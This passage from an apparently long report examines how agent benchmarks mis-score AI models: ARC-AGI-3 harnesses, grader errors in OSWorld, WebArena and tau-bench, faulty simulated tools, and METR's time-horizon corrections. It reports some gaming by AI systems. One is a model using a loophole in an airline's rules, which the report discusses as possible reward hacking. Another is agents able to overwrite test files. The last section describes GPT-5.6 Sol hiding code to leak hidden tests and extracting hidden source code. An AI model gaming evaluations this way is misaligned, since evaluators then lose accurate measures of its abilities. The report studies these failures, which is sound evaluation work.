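The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels, but the gap between the two harnesses is large at every level. Effort hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter but strongly affects it with the Standard harness, perhaps because a model that has lost its earlier reasoning has to redo more of it at each turn. The Standard runs also cost more, at $26,000 to $50,000 each, compared with $17,000 to $23,000 for the Provider Adapter runs.

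ARC Prize says the Standard score gives an "apples-to-apples comparison across providers" because every model gets the same minimal interface. It adds that the harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to keep in its notes, and that a future artificial general intelligence should manage under those conditions. In its view, the Provider Adapter instead measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9% and describes the benchmark as saturated.

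As a result, ARC Prize changed its rules and now reports both scores, labeling each one. A November 2026 copy of its testing policy makes the same distinction. Tools such as code execution remain off unless the published configuration enables them. The policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run and lists no exceptions, but all twelve Astra runs exceeded that limit.

### Lost information or outside help

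OpenAI's models keep their reasoning and compact their history in ChatGPT and Codex, and OpenAI trained them to work that way. The people who set the human baseline had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. On this reading, the Standard harness removes an ability the model normally has, and 62.7% understates the performance a customer would get.

ARC Prize also has a good argument. Deciding what is worth remembering is part of learning an unfamiliar game, and the Standard harness tests this openly. A better compaction feature from a developer could raise a score without a better model. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) shows how much a set-up can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in ARC Prize's harness and 85.1% in NVIDIA's, which gave it a Python environment for simulating the game, a memory system and a 50-line guide to the method.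 The higher score is a result of the model and its tools together, and ARC Prize says the same of a test in which Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planners.

The Provider Adapter's two features give the model much less help than that. Neither contains any knowledge of the games, and the reasoning the harness returns is the model's own. They also worked on games the public has never seen, unlike the hand-built scaffold that fell from 97.1% to 0%. But outsiders cannot inspect the retained reasoning or the developer's compaction, so ARC Prize cannot rule out that some of the work of solving the games happens there.

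The same set-up may also affect some models more than others, as CORE-Bench's common scaffold did. A model trained to rely on retained reasoning probably loses more in the Standard harness than one that habitually writes everything down.

### Taking the gap apart

Changing one component at a time can tell the readings apart. If most of the gap closes with a plain summary that the model under test writes itself, a method available to any provider's model, then the Standard harness was losing information. If the gap closes only with the developer's own features, the second reading becomes more plausible.

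In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried this with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. He ran four versions of ARC Prize's harness. The first is close to the Standard harness, and the last is the Provider Adapter.

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning returned | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
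| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summaries and notes together closed 86% of the gap without any of the private reasoning. They raised scores on two of the four games from 18 and 5 to a perfect 100. On a third game no version scored above 14.3, so memory was not what limited the model. The model did much better with the full Provider Adapter only on the fourth game (73 against 41), where the run with summaries and notes had ended early on an error. Taken at face value, these results mean that most of the gap came from lost information that a provider-neutral method could have saved.

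Lencevicius acknowledges that the experiment is small. He counted one run for each version and game, and two runs of the first version on the same game scored 58 and 18. He also chose games with a large published gap. The contribution of returned reasoning is especially uncertain. He measures it as the step from the third row to the last, which is 57% of the gap, but it falls to 35% if he counts an earlier run that he had replaced. In that run, the model used all 8,192 tokens allowed for a summary on reasoning and returned nothing four times in a row, which ended the game. ARC Prize's harness has since dropped that limit. Lencevicius did not test summaries, notes and returned reasoning together.

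Astra's own scores also suggest this. At effort "none" the model should have little or no private reasoning to lose, yet the Provider Adapter still scored 61.5 points higher. If the setting switches reasoning off, nearly all of that gap must come from the treatment of old turns or the format of the conversation.

In a second experiment, Lencevicius tested when forgetting matters, using short artificial episodes in which the agent sees a fact early and has to pick it from ten options later, after the harness has dropped the turn that contained it. OpenAI's small model gpt-6-luna answered correctly in all 200 episodes where it could look the fact up again, and in 15 of 200 where it could not, about what guessing would give. With the full history, it made no mistakes in either case. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same contrast. The invitation to take notes raised gpt-6-luna's score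 only to 28.5%, because its notes seldom contained the fact, though it used the fact every time they did.

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent can often rediscover a forgotten rule by trying the button again, but each extra action lowers its score. Forgetting should also hurt more in later levels, and the published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 25 public games fit that. With the Standard harness, the model cleared 83% of the early levels it reached and 58% of those from the fourth level on. With the Provider Adapter, it cleared 94% and 84%. Lencevicius warns that these rates largely reflect where each run stopped, because each run has at most one level that it reached but did not clear.

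A run of Astra with neutral summaries and an invitation to take notes would settle the question, but nobody has published one. A score near 99% would mean that the Standard harness had hidden more than a third of what the model could do. A score near 63% would point to the developer's features as the source of the gain, and the next step would be to test whether they preserve the model's own reasoning or add to it. Running several companies' models more than once each in the same neutral setup would also show whether the Standard harness ranks them correctly.

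## Correct actions marked wrong in desktop, web and customer-service tests

An agent can finish the job and still score zero because the grader marks a correct result wrong. Tests of everyday computer work are prone to this fault because there are many acceptable ways to format a document, find a product or help an airline passenger, and whoever writes the grader has to foresee them all. Reviewers who re-marked 150 recorded failures on five such benchmarks in July 2026 judged about 15% of the verdicts wrong. Other reviewers found the opposite fault: some graders gave full marks to an agent that did nothing.

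### What the graders look at

Most of these benchmarks grade the state the agent leaves the computer in. OSWorld gives the agent a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with ordinary programs such as a browser and a word processor. When the agent stops, a script reads a file, a setting or an open page and compares it with the expected value. In tau-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop, and the grader mainly compares the company's database with the one a correct agent would leave.

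WebArena uses working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and other websites, which testers run themselves. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark that reuses WebArena's grading, describes three kinds of check:

- A text check compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, the two must match exactly, the answer must contain the reference, or a language model decides whether they mean the same.
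- An address check compares the page on which the agent finished with the expected page.
- A page check reads particular elements of a page after the agent has acted, for example to see whether a change took effect.

None of these checks depends on the route an agent takes, so an unusual route fails only when it ends in a state or an answer that the grader's author did not list. For example, if a task asks for a price and the reference answer is "25.00", an agent that answers "$25" fails an exact-match check. A looser check, which requires only that the answer contain the reference, would pass an agent that copies out every price in the shop.

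Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned such problems into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They use it to check whether an agent can pass a task if and only if it has the ability in question, and whether the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven fell short on task design and seven on grading.

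### Re-marking 150 recorded failures

The July 2026 audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, measured how often attempts recorded as failures had been marked wrongly. The researchers sampled public records, with screenshots, of attempts that had scored zero, and ran no new agents. The OSWorld attempts came from OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark, and the rest from a collection covering four web benchmarks. After setting aside eight attempts to test their labelling rules, the researchers had 150 left.

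Two language models that can read images, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, labelled every attempt without seeing each other's labels. They chose from four verdicts: the agent really failed, the grader rejected work that met the task, the task was broken, or the evidence was inconclusive. For real failures, they also named the agent's mistake. The models disagreed about the verdict or the mistake in 74 attempts. Two groups of people then labelled those 74, plus 30 on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These 104 attempts received the human label, by majority vote where people disagreed, and the other 46 kept the models' shared label.

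| Benchmark | Attempts | Agent failures | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (open-web questions) | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
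| Share | 100% | 81.3% | 10.7% | 4.7% | 3.3% |

Grader errors and broken tasks together make up 15.3% of the recorded failures, with a margin of error from 10.4% to 22.0%. The figures for single benchmarks are much less certain. For WorkArena, no errors were found in 24 attempts, but the error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

The faults varied with the type of benchmark. One WebArena task asked about book recommendations on a forum, and the grader rejected the agent's answer even though it correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, and one agent looking for a restaurant got an error on one search engine and a human-verification check on another. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

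The agents themselves caused most of the failures. In 36 of the 122 real failures, the main mistake was repeating an action that had no effect. One WorkArena agent clicked the same button 27 times although the screen did not change.

The 15.3% also depends on who judges, which the margin of error does not cover. On the 104 attempts that people reviewed, which include all the disputed ones, the Claude model judged 7.7% of the verdicts to be wrong, while one of the human groups put the figure at 20.2%. The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of these attempts. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 grader errors instead of 14, and the Claude model found 6 instead of 10. An auditor who has only the text of an agent's actions would therefore miss many correct attempts.

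If 10.7% of failures are grader errors, an agent that scores 50% loses about 5 points and one that scores 30% loses about 7.5. Any false passes would offset these losses, but the audit could not estimate how many there were because it examined no passes. The two kinds of error would cancel out if 10.7% of the first agent's passes were false, or a quarter of the second's.

### OSWorld and the websites that changed

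Some OSWorld tasks have the agent use public websites in Chrome. The grading script often looks for one page element by its position or label in the page's code. If the site's owner redesigns the page, the script finds nothing and records a failure, even if the agent completed the task.

Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section had broken since the benchmark's release because websites had changed. They report that this lowered the section score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 points. But 13 of 46 is 28%, so the loss could be that large only if UI-TARS would have passed every broken task. If it would have passed 40% of them, its later score on the whole repaired benchmark, the loss would be about 11 points. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, the 13 broken tasks could lower a score by at most 3.5 points.

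The Chrome tasks were only part of the problem. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, describes in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) how about ten people spent two months on roughly 300 faults that several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, had reported. The lab had already spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the first release in 2024, which suggests that the faults did not come from carelessness.

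Many of the faults arose because nobody had foreseen a correct answer. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. Selecting both paragraphs at once changes the empty line too, while formatting them separately does not, and the corrected grader has to accept both results. Another task asks the agent to join two data files without saying what to do with the second file's header row. In a third type of task, agents are supposed to recognise that the request is impossible, but some found a way to do it, for example by installing an extension that changes a code editor's background.

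Other tasks failed before the agent did anything. The set-up script pressed the down key eight times to place the cursor on the ninth line of a document, but the cursor ended up elsewhere if the word processor was still loading. OSWorld also kept its files on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked all downloads when too many people used it.

The maintainers mostly changed the graders and left the instructions alone, to keep old and new scores as comparable as possible. The new scripts check a page's address instead of its code where possible, tolerate small differences in colour and ignore currency signs in spreadsheets. Where a website kept blocking automated visitors, the maintainers moved the task to a similar site.

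It is hard to tell how much these repairs changed the scores. XLANG Lab reran many agents and reported a top score of 60.8%, for CoACT-1, but did not show any agent's old score alongside its new one. Even that comparison would mix several effects, because some document tasks now give partial credit instead of all or nothing. Before the repair, testers had also privately corrected faults or changed tasks to get higher scores, so two published OSWorld scores may come from different versions of the test.

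XLANG Lab says that CoACT-1 reached 84.4% of human performance, which it calculates by dividing the agent's score on the repaired tasks by the 72% that people scored in the original study. If faulty graders also marked some of those people's correct work wrong, people would score higher on the repaired tasks, and the agent's percentage of human performance would be lower.

The July 2026 audit found errors remaining after the repair. Of the 57 failed attempts it covered on the repaired version of OSWorld, eight were correct solutions that the graders had rejected and two involved broken tasks, together 17.5%. Looser graders may also have let some wrong work through. The project page, *OSWorld*, now directs visitors to OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026. The new version has 108 workflows, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, and reports partial as well as full completion.

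### WebArena's strict and loose matching

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, had GPT-5.5 attempt all 165 tasks in a shortened version of WebArena. They then checked every attempt marked as failed against the state of the website, the screenshots and the final answer, and changed it to a pass only if this evidence showed that the agent had met the request. They gave no credit for the agent's own claims of success.

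They tested four settings, with limits of 15 and 25 steps. The agent always had a memory aid that kept notes on what it had verified. In two settings, it also had written directions for the type of task that did not include the answer.

| Support | Step limit | Passes, original grader | Passes after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory aid | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) |
| Memory aid and directions | 15 | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) |
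| Memory aid | 25 | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) |
| Memory aid and directions | 25 | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) |

The reviewers found 9 to 14 passes per setting that had been marked as failures, and counting them raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 points. The causes included correct answers in the wrong format, changes to a website that the grader did not detect, and attempts where the agent reached a valid result but ended in a way the grader did not accept.

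The correction changes the apparent effect of the step limit. Under the original grader, the agent with only the memory aid had six fewer passes when given ten more steps. After the review, the difference is one pass. This may be because an agent with steps to spare is more likely to continue after it has finished, and so to end in a form that the grader rejects. At 15 steps, the directions seemed to make no difference before the review and added three passes after it, but neither that gain nor the six-pass gain at 25 steps is statistically significant.

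About 8% to 11% of the recorded failures in this study were grader errors. That is lower than the July audit's 22% for WebArena, but the audit's figure comes from 5 attempts out of 23, with a margin of error from about 10% to 42%.

Gan and colleagues did not recheck the passes either, and WebArena's graders have faults that raise scores. Zhu and colleagues found that the looser text check gives credit to answers padded with irrelevant material. On tasks whose correct answer is "N/A", the language model used as a judge accepted an empty reply. They estimate that these faults make scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high. The errors found by the two studies are similar enough in size to offset much of each other, but subtracting one figure from the other would not give a true score because the studies tested different agents.

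ServiceNow, a business software company, released WebArena Verified, a corrected version of WebArena, in 2025. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), which tested an agent on it, lists the improvements as audited tasks and reference answers, graders that always give the same verdict on the same evidence, and data with version numbers. One of the new graders checks the agent's answer, and another checks the requests the browser sent to the website. A request to save a form is better evidence of a change than text on a page, which a redesign could move.

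The new graders assume that the agent uses a browser, and some of them did not suit the agent in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026). To compare that agent fairly with a browser agent, the paper kept the corrected instructions but went back to WebArena's older text and page checks for many tasks. It also left out some tasks, including those that span several websites, which reduced the set to 581.

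*Web$hell* (2026) gives results for 789 of the 812 WebArena Verified tasks because its authors could not download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 need. Two WebArena Verified scores can therefore come from different sets of tasks and different graders.

### Silence, refusal and a changed flight

Some customers in tau-bench ask for something the company's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A correct agent refuses and leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, and so passes. These requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

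In a few other tasks, 2% in airline and 3.6% in retail, any reply that contains certain text from the database passes. An agent that recites the whole database passes those too, which brings the total for airline to 40%. An agent could therefore score 35% on the airline tasks with no ability to serve a customer. Comparing databases cannot distinguish a reasoned refusal from no reply, so the grader would also have to check what the agent told the customer. Terminal-Bench catches this kind of fault with a control run that submits nothing.

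The same kind of task can also fail an agent that helps the customer. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of the model, describes a case from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later. The airline does not allow changes to basic economy flights, so the benchmark requires a refusal. Opus 4.5 noticed that the rules let every passenger change cabin and let passengers in higher cabins change flights, so it planned to upgrade the ticket and then move the flights, at a higher price for the customer. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

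Anthropic calls the solution legitimate and, in an engineering post, describes it as better for the user. The company has an interest in presenting its model's failures as cleverness, but it also acknowledges that getting around an intended limit could in other settings count as reward hacking, where a model satisfies the letter of an objective in a way its designers did not want.

Whether this was a false failure depends on what the task is meant to test. The rules as written allowed each of the two steps, and a human agent could have offered them. If the airline wanted to prevent such changes by any route, though, the model defeated the purpose of the rule. The model's system card (a technical report), quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes two loopholes of this kind that lowered the model's scores because the marking guide required an outright refusal. When Anthropic reworded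 the policy to say that no route to a change was acceptable, the model stopped using them. The original task therefore looks underspecified, since the model could follow the intended rule once it was written down.

Most of the other faults that Zhu and colleagues measured raised scores, as tau-bench's credit for empty responses did. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests tried too few kinds of input. Of the newly measured cases, only OSWorld's score was too low. Zhu and colleagues looked for shortcuts and tried them out, whereas the July audit read only failures, so the former were likely to find scores that were too high and the latter scores that were too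 low.

### Tools that report work they have not done

Even a careful comparison of databases depends on the agent's tools doing what their descriptions promise. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether they do in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, a September study of 34 simulated tools from four benchmarks. For three of the benchmarks, they rewrote the promises in each tool's description as conditions that a program can check. The program records the simulated world before and after calling the tool and compares the two records. For the fourth, MedAgentBench, they checked the code against the descriptions by hand. They confirmed seven defects in tools and one in a grader.

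MedAgentBench simulates a hospital's patient records. When an agent sends a request to change a record, the software replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code makes the change. The benchmark's designers chose this simplification and described it in their paper, but they did not tell the agent. The grader looks for the success message as evidence, and it does not check the record in any of the 150 tasks that call for a change.

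The published success rates on these tasks, from 0% to 71.3% across 12 models, therefore measure how often a model composed the right request. They overstate how often records changed, since none ever did. They may be about what the models would achieve with a working system, though a real system could reject requests that the simulation accepts. The defect could also hurt a careful agent that reads the record back after its request, since it will find the old value and may repeat the request or report a failure.

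A tool in tau2-bench's telecom tasks can also make scores too high. It adds mobile data to a customer's line, and its description requires the line to be active, but someone had disabled the code that checks this. In a test, the tool added 40 gigabytes to a suspended line and billed the customer $80.

To see whether this could change a grade, Bellibatlu and colleagues altered the reference solutions of the 1,120 telecom tasks that use the tool so that each one suspended the line first and reactivated it afterwards. The grader passed all 1,120 with the faulty tool but failed them all once the check was restored, because the tool then rejected the request to add data. An agent that ignores the rule would therefore pass when the tool should have returned an error.

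However, none of the original reference solutions adds data to a suspended line, and the audit did not measure how often real agents do. The 1,120 figure counts the tasks that the researchers altered, so it does not estimate how many published passes are false.

A tool that ignores part of a correct request can lower an agent's score. In AgentDojo, a security benchmark, an agent may tell a simulated bank to stop a scheduled payment from recurring. The tool ignores that instruction but reports that it has updated the payment, so a grader that checks whether the payment still recurs would mark the correct call wrong. The effect on published scores is probably small, because the audit could confirm only one of the 16 banking tasks as having a grader that checks this setting, and that task's reference solution does not use the tool.

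A tool error can also leave the score unaffected. When a tau2-bench agent cancels a flight reservation, the tool never releases the seats. The grader compares the agent's database with one produced by running the reference solution through the same tool, so both contain the same mistake.

It is unknown how much these defects distort scores in general. The researchers chose two of the benchmarks because they already knew of defects there, and they found seven of the eight confirmed problems by reading code, without running any tool. Their checking program caught only 11 of the 44 faults they planted in real tools to test it. They examined every tool that changes something only in AgentDojo, where at least 5 of the 25 such tools did not do what their descriptions said.

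Bellibatlu and colleagues reported their findings to the maintainers of three of the benchmarks on 12 September. The fourth project does not accept outside reports. The researchers would count a corrected description as a full repair, because an agent that knows about a simplification can account for it.

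## METR's repairs to the tasks behind its time horizons

On most benchmarks, one broken task in a hundred lowers an agent's score by at most one point. METR instead reports a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. AISI uses a similar measure for its cyber tests, with a different success rate. A few faulty tasks can move METR's horizon by hours. In January 2026 METR changed or removed 68 of its 170 tasks and added 73, and the horizons of recent models rose. In March it fixed a statistical mistake that had made recent horizons too long. In June it found that one model's horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating.

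### From passes and failures to hours

METR's suite consists of automatically graded software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks under roughly the same conditions as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. The length measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

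The agent attempts each task about six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's recorded passes and failures most likely. The same curve gives horizons at other success rates, such as the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1.

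Suppose an agent attempts ten one-hour tasks and passes eight, and attempts ten eight-hour tasks and passes five. With only two task lengths, the curve runs exactly through both success rates, and the 50% horizon is eight hours. Now suppose faulty graders reject two of the agent's five correct solutions to the eight-hour tasks. Its success rate on those tasks falls to 30%, and its horizon falls to about 3.6 hours. Its overall success rate falls much less, from 65% to 55%.

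METR's real suite has many lengths, so each task has less influence, but long tasks are scarce. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 current tasks are 16 hours or longer. Scarcity also affected earlier models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed all six tasks between two and four hours. The fitted curve then fell below the margin of error for the model's results on tasks between half an hour and two hours. Most of the six were hacking exercises, and the post suggests that Anthropic had been cautious about training its model to hack. If so, the model failed them more because of their subject than their length.

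False failures on short tasks can lengthen a 50% horizon, so repairing a broken task can shorten it. Suppose a stronger agent passes nine of the ten one-hour tasks and six of the ten eight-hour tasks, which gives a horizon of about 12.8 hours. If a fault turns one of the nine passes into a failure, the curve becomes flatter and falls to 50% at about 18.9 hours. METR saw this effect when it changed every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a pass. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

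### Why a 99% horizon needs almost perfect tasks

A 99% horizon would be useful because some work is worth giving to an agent only if the agent almost never fails. With β at 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have a 99% horizon of about five minutes. In a post on the limits of the method, METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

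If 2% of the tasks in every length band were broken, even a flawless agent would pass only 98% of tasks. No model could reach 99% at any length, so METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero. If 1% were broken, an agent could reach 99% only by passing every working task on every attempt.

Such faults shorten the 50% horizon much less. If a share b of the tasks is broken at every length, the horizon is multiplied by (1 − 2b)^(1/β). With β at 1, it shrinks by 4% when b is 2% and by 30% when b is 15%.

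### Time Horizon 1.1

METR called its repaired suite Time Horizon 1.1. It dropped 15 of the original 170 tasks, updated 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. Of the 53 updated tasks, 27 received a new definition, 13 a new estimate of how long the task takes a human, and 13 both. METR's general reasons for the updates and removals were confusing descriptions, scoring errors, and tasks that were easy to cheat. Confusing descriptions and scoring errors can cause false failures, while cheating causes false passes. METR did not publish how many tasks had each problem.

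The new tasks came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that had supplied many of the originals. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the margins of error for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and uses estimated times for the rest.

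METR lists old and new horizons for seven models, in minutes:

| Model | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

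The order of the seven models stayed the same, and all but one of the new values lie within the old margins of error. The trend changed more, because older models' horizons fell and recent models' rose. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, which raises the growth in horizons over a year from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old values for models from before 2023.

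METR changed its software at the same time, moving from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. It ran three models on both suites with both programs, so readers can compare the two changes. The horizons are again in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
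| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the new tasks, the choice between Vivaria and Inspect made little difference. On the old ones, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and METR thinks this is because Vivaria's scaffold helped them perform slightly better. The change of tasks had the larger effect on o3, raising its time horizon by 23% with Vivaria and 53% with Inspect.

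METR did not separate the effect of the repairs from that of the new tasks. It thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the originals, which would change the estimates even if none of the old tasks had been faulty. GPT-5's 55% rise therefore does not measure how much broken tasks had lowered its estimate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's public data, counts 155 tasks in both versions. Fitting the curve to those tasks alone, before and after the repairs, would better isolate the effect of the repairs. The comparison would also need to hold the human times fixed, because METR revised 26 of them, and a new time moves a task along the curve even if the agents' results stay the same.

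### A threshold that contradicted the instructions

Anthropic reports that METR found several of its tasks had instructions to optimise until reaching a stated score, while the grader required a higher one. For example, if the instructions asked for 90% accuracy and the grader required more than 90%, an agent that stopped at exactly 90% would fail, while one that ignored the target and continued to 91% would pass. According to Anthropic, this penalised models like Claude for following the instructions.

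The reference solution might not expose this fault, because a solution that overshoots the target still passes the grader. Reading the failed attempts would expose it, because they show clearly when an agent stopped on target. Anthropic has an interest in explaining away Claude's failures, but it credits METR with the discovery. It does not say how many tasks were affected or how the fault changed any model's time horizon. The tasks may be among those METR repaired in January because of scoring errors.

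### Claude Code and Codex against METR's own scaffolds

A poor scaffold can also shorten a time horizon, much as CORE-Agent lowered Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench. Some readers suspected that METR's plain scaffolds were holding models back, and in February 2026 METR reported testing this with two models.

METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the agent take an action, see the result and repeat. In its other main scaffold, Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy before each action, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The agent then takes the best-rated one. METR had measured Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the products that the models' developers had tuned for them.

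METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of its data to allow for chance. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither was clearly better. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of them, so Codex may have been worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

To look for faults that might have put the commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, at a disadvantage, METR read the transcripts of tasks on which they had done much worse than its own scaffolds. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs as correct. This check could only help Claude Code and Codex, and they still showed no advantage afterwards, which is fairly good evidence that they had none. METR also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million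 tokens instead of 8 million, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

The transcripts suggest that Claude Code and Codex did no better partly because they usually work under human supervision but worked alone in METR's tests. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who did not exist. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. In another task, which allowed a limited number of queries to a function, it used most of them in a script that did not print the results.

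The finding covers two models, and METR describes its adaptations of the two products as rough. The special version of GPT-5 for Codex might have done better, though METR doubts that it would have doubled the horizon. METR also suggests, based on preliminary measurements, that it had matched each model with the better of its own two scaffolds. The result does not contradict the one on CORE-Bench, where the weaker scaffold was a different program, but it shows that a developer's own scaffold does not have an advantage on every benchmark.

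### Corrections that shortened recent horizons

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The fit included a penalty on β, a technique called regularization that is used to stop a curve from following noise too closely. The penalty was strong enough to make every curve too flat. For a strong model, whose horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon is longer. METR weakened the penalty until it had no practical effect, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

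The correction did not change the tasks or the agents' results. It lowered recent horizons more than early ones, so it must also have slowed the measured trend somewhat. A 20% cut would more than cancel the 11% that Opus 4.5 gained in January, though METR's 20% is a maximum for recent models and not the value for Opus 4.5.

METR then tried other reasonable ways to draw the curve, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. A version that used one β for all models made the best predictions on held-out tasks. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from a handful of research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised research tasks. METR regards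 the high scores as probably legitimate, and the drop as a sign of how much a few tasks can matter.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Many of the tasks listed as longest probably appear so long because their times were overestimated, which lengthens the horizons of the best models. METR's attempt to remove this noise lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25% to 40%, with a large margin of error.

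METR leaves out the times of people who tried a task and failed, partly because they often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took these failed attempts into account, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single model's estimated horizon.

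Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's straight-line link between a task's length and its difficulty for AI with a flexible one. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

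### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR also routinely checks for false passes. It uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs for suspected cheating, and several people review the flagged runs and decide the scores. Its standard method counts a confirmed cheat as a failure, which usually lowers the time horizon.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for the method to work. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with ReAct. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

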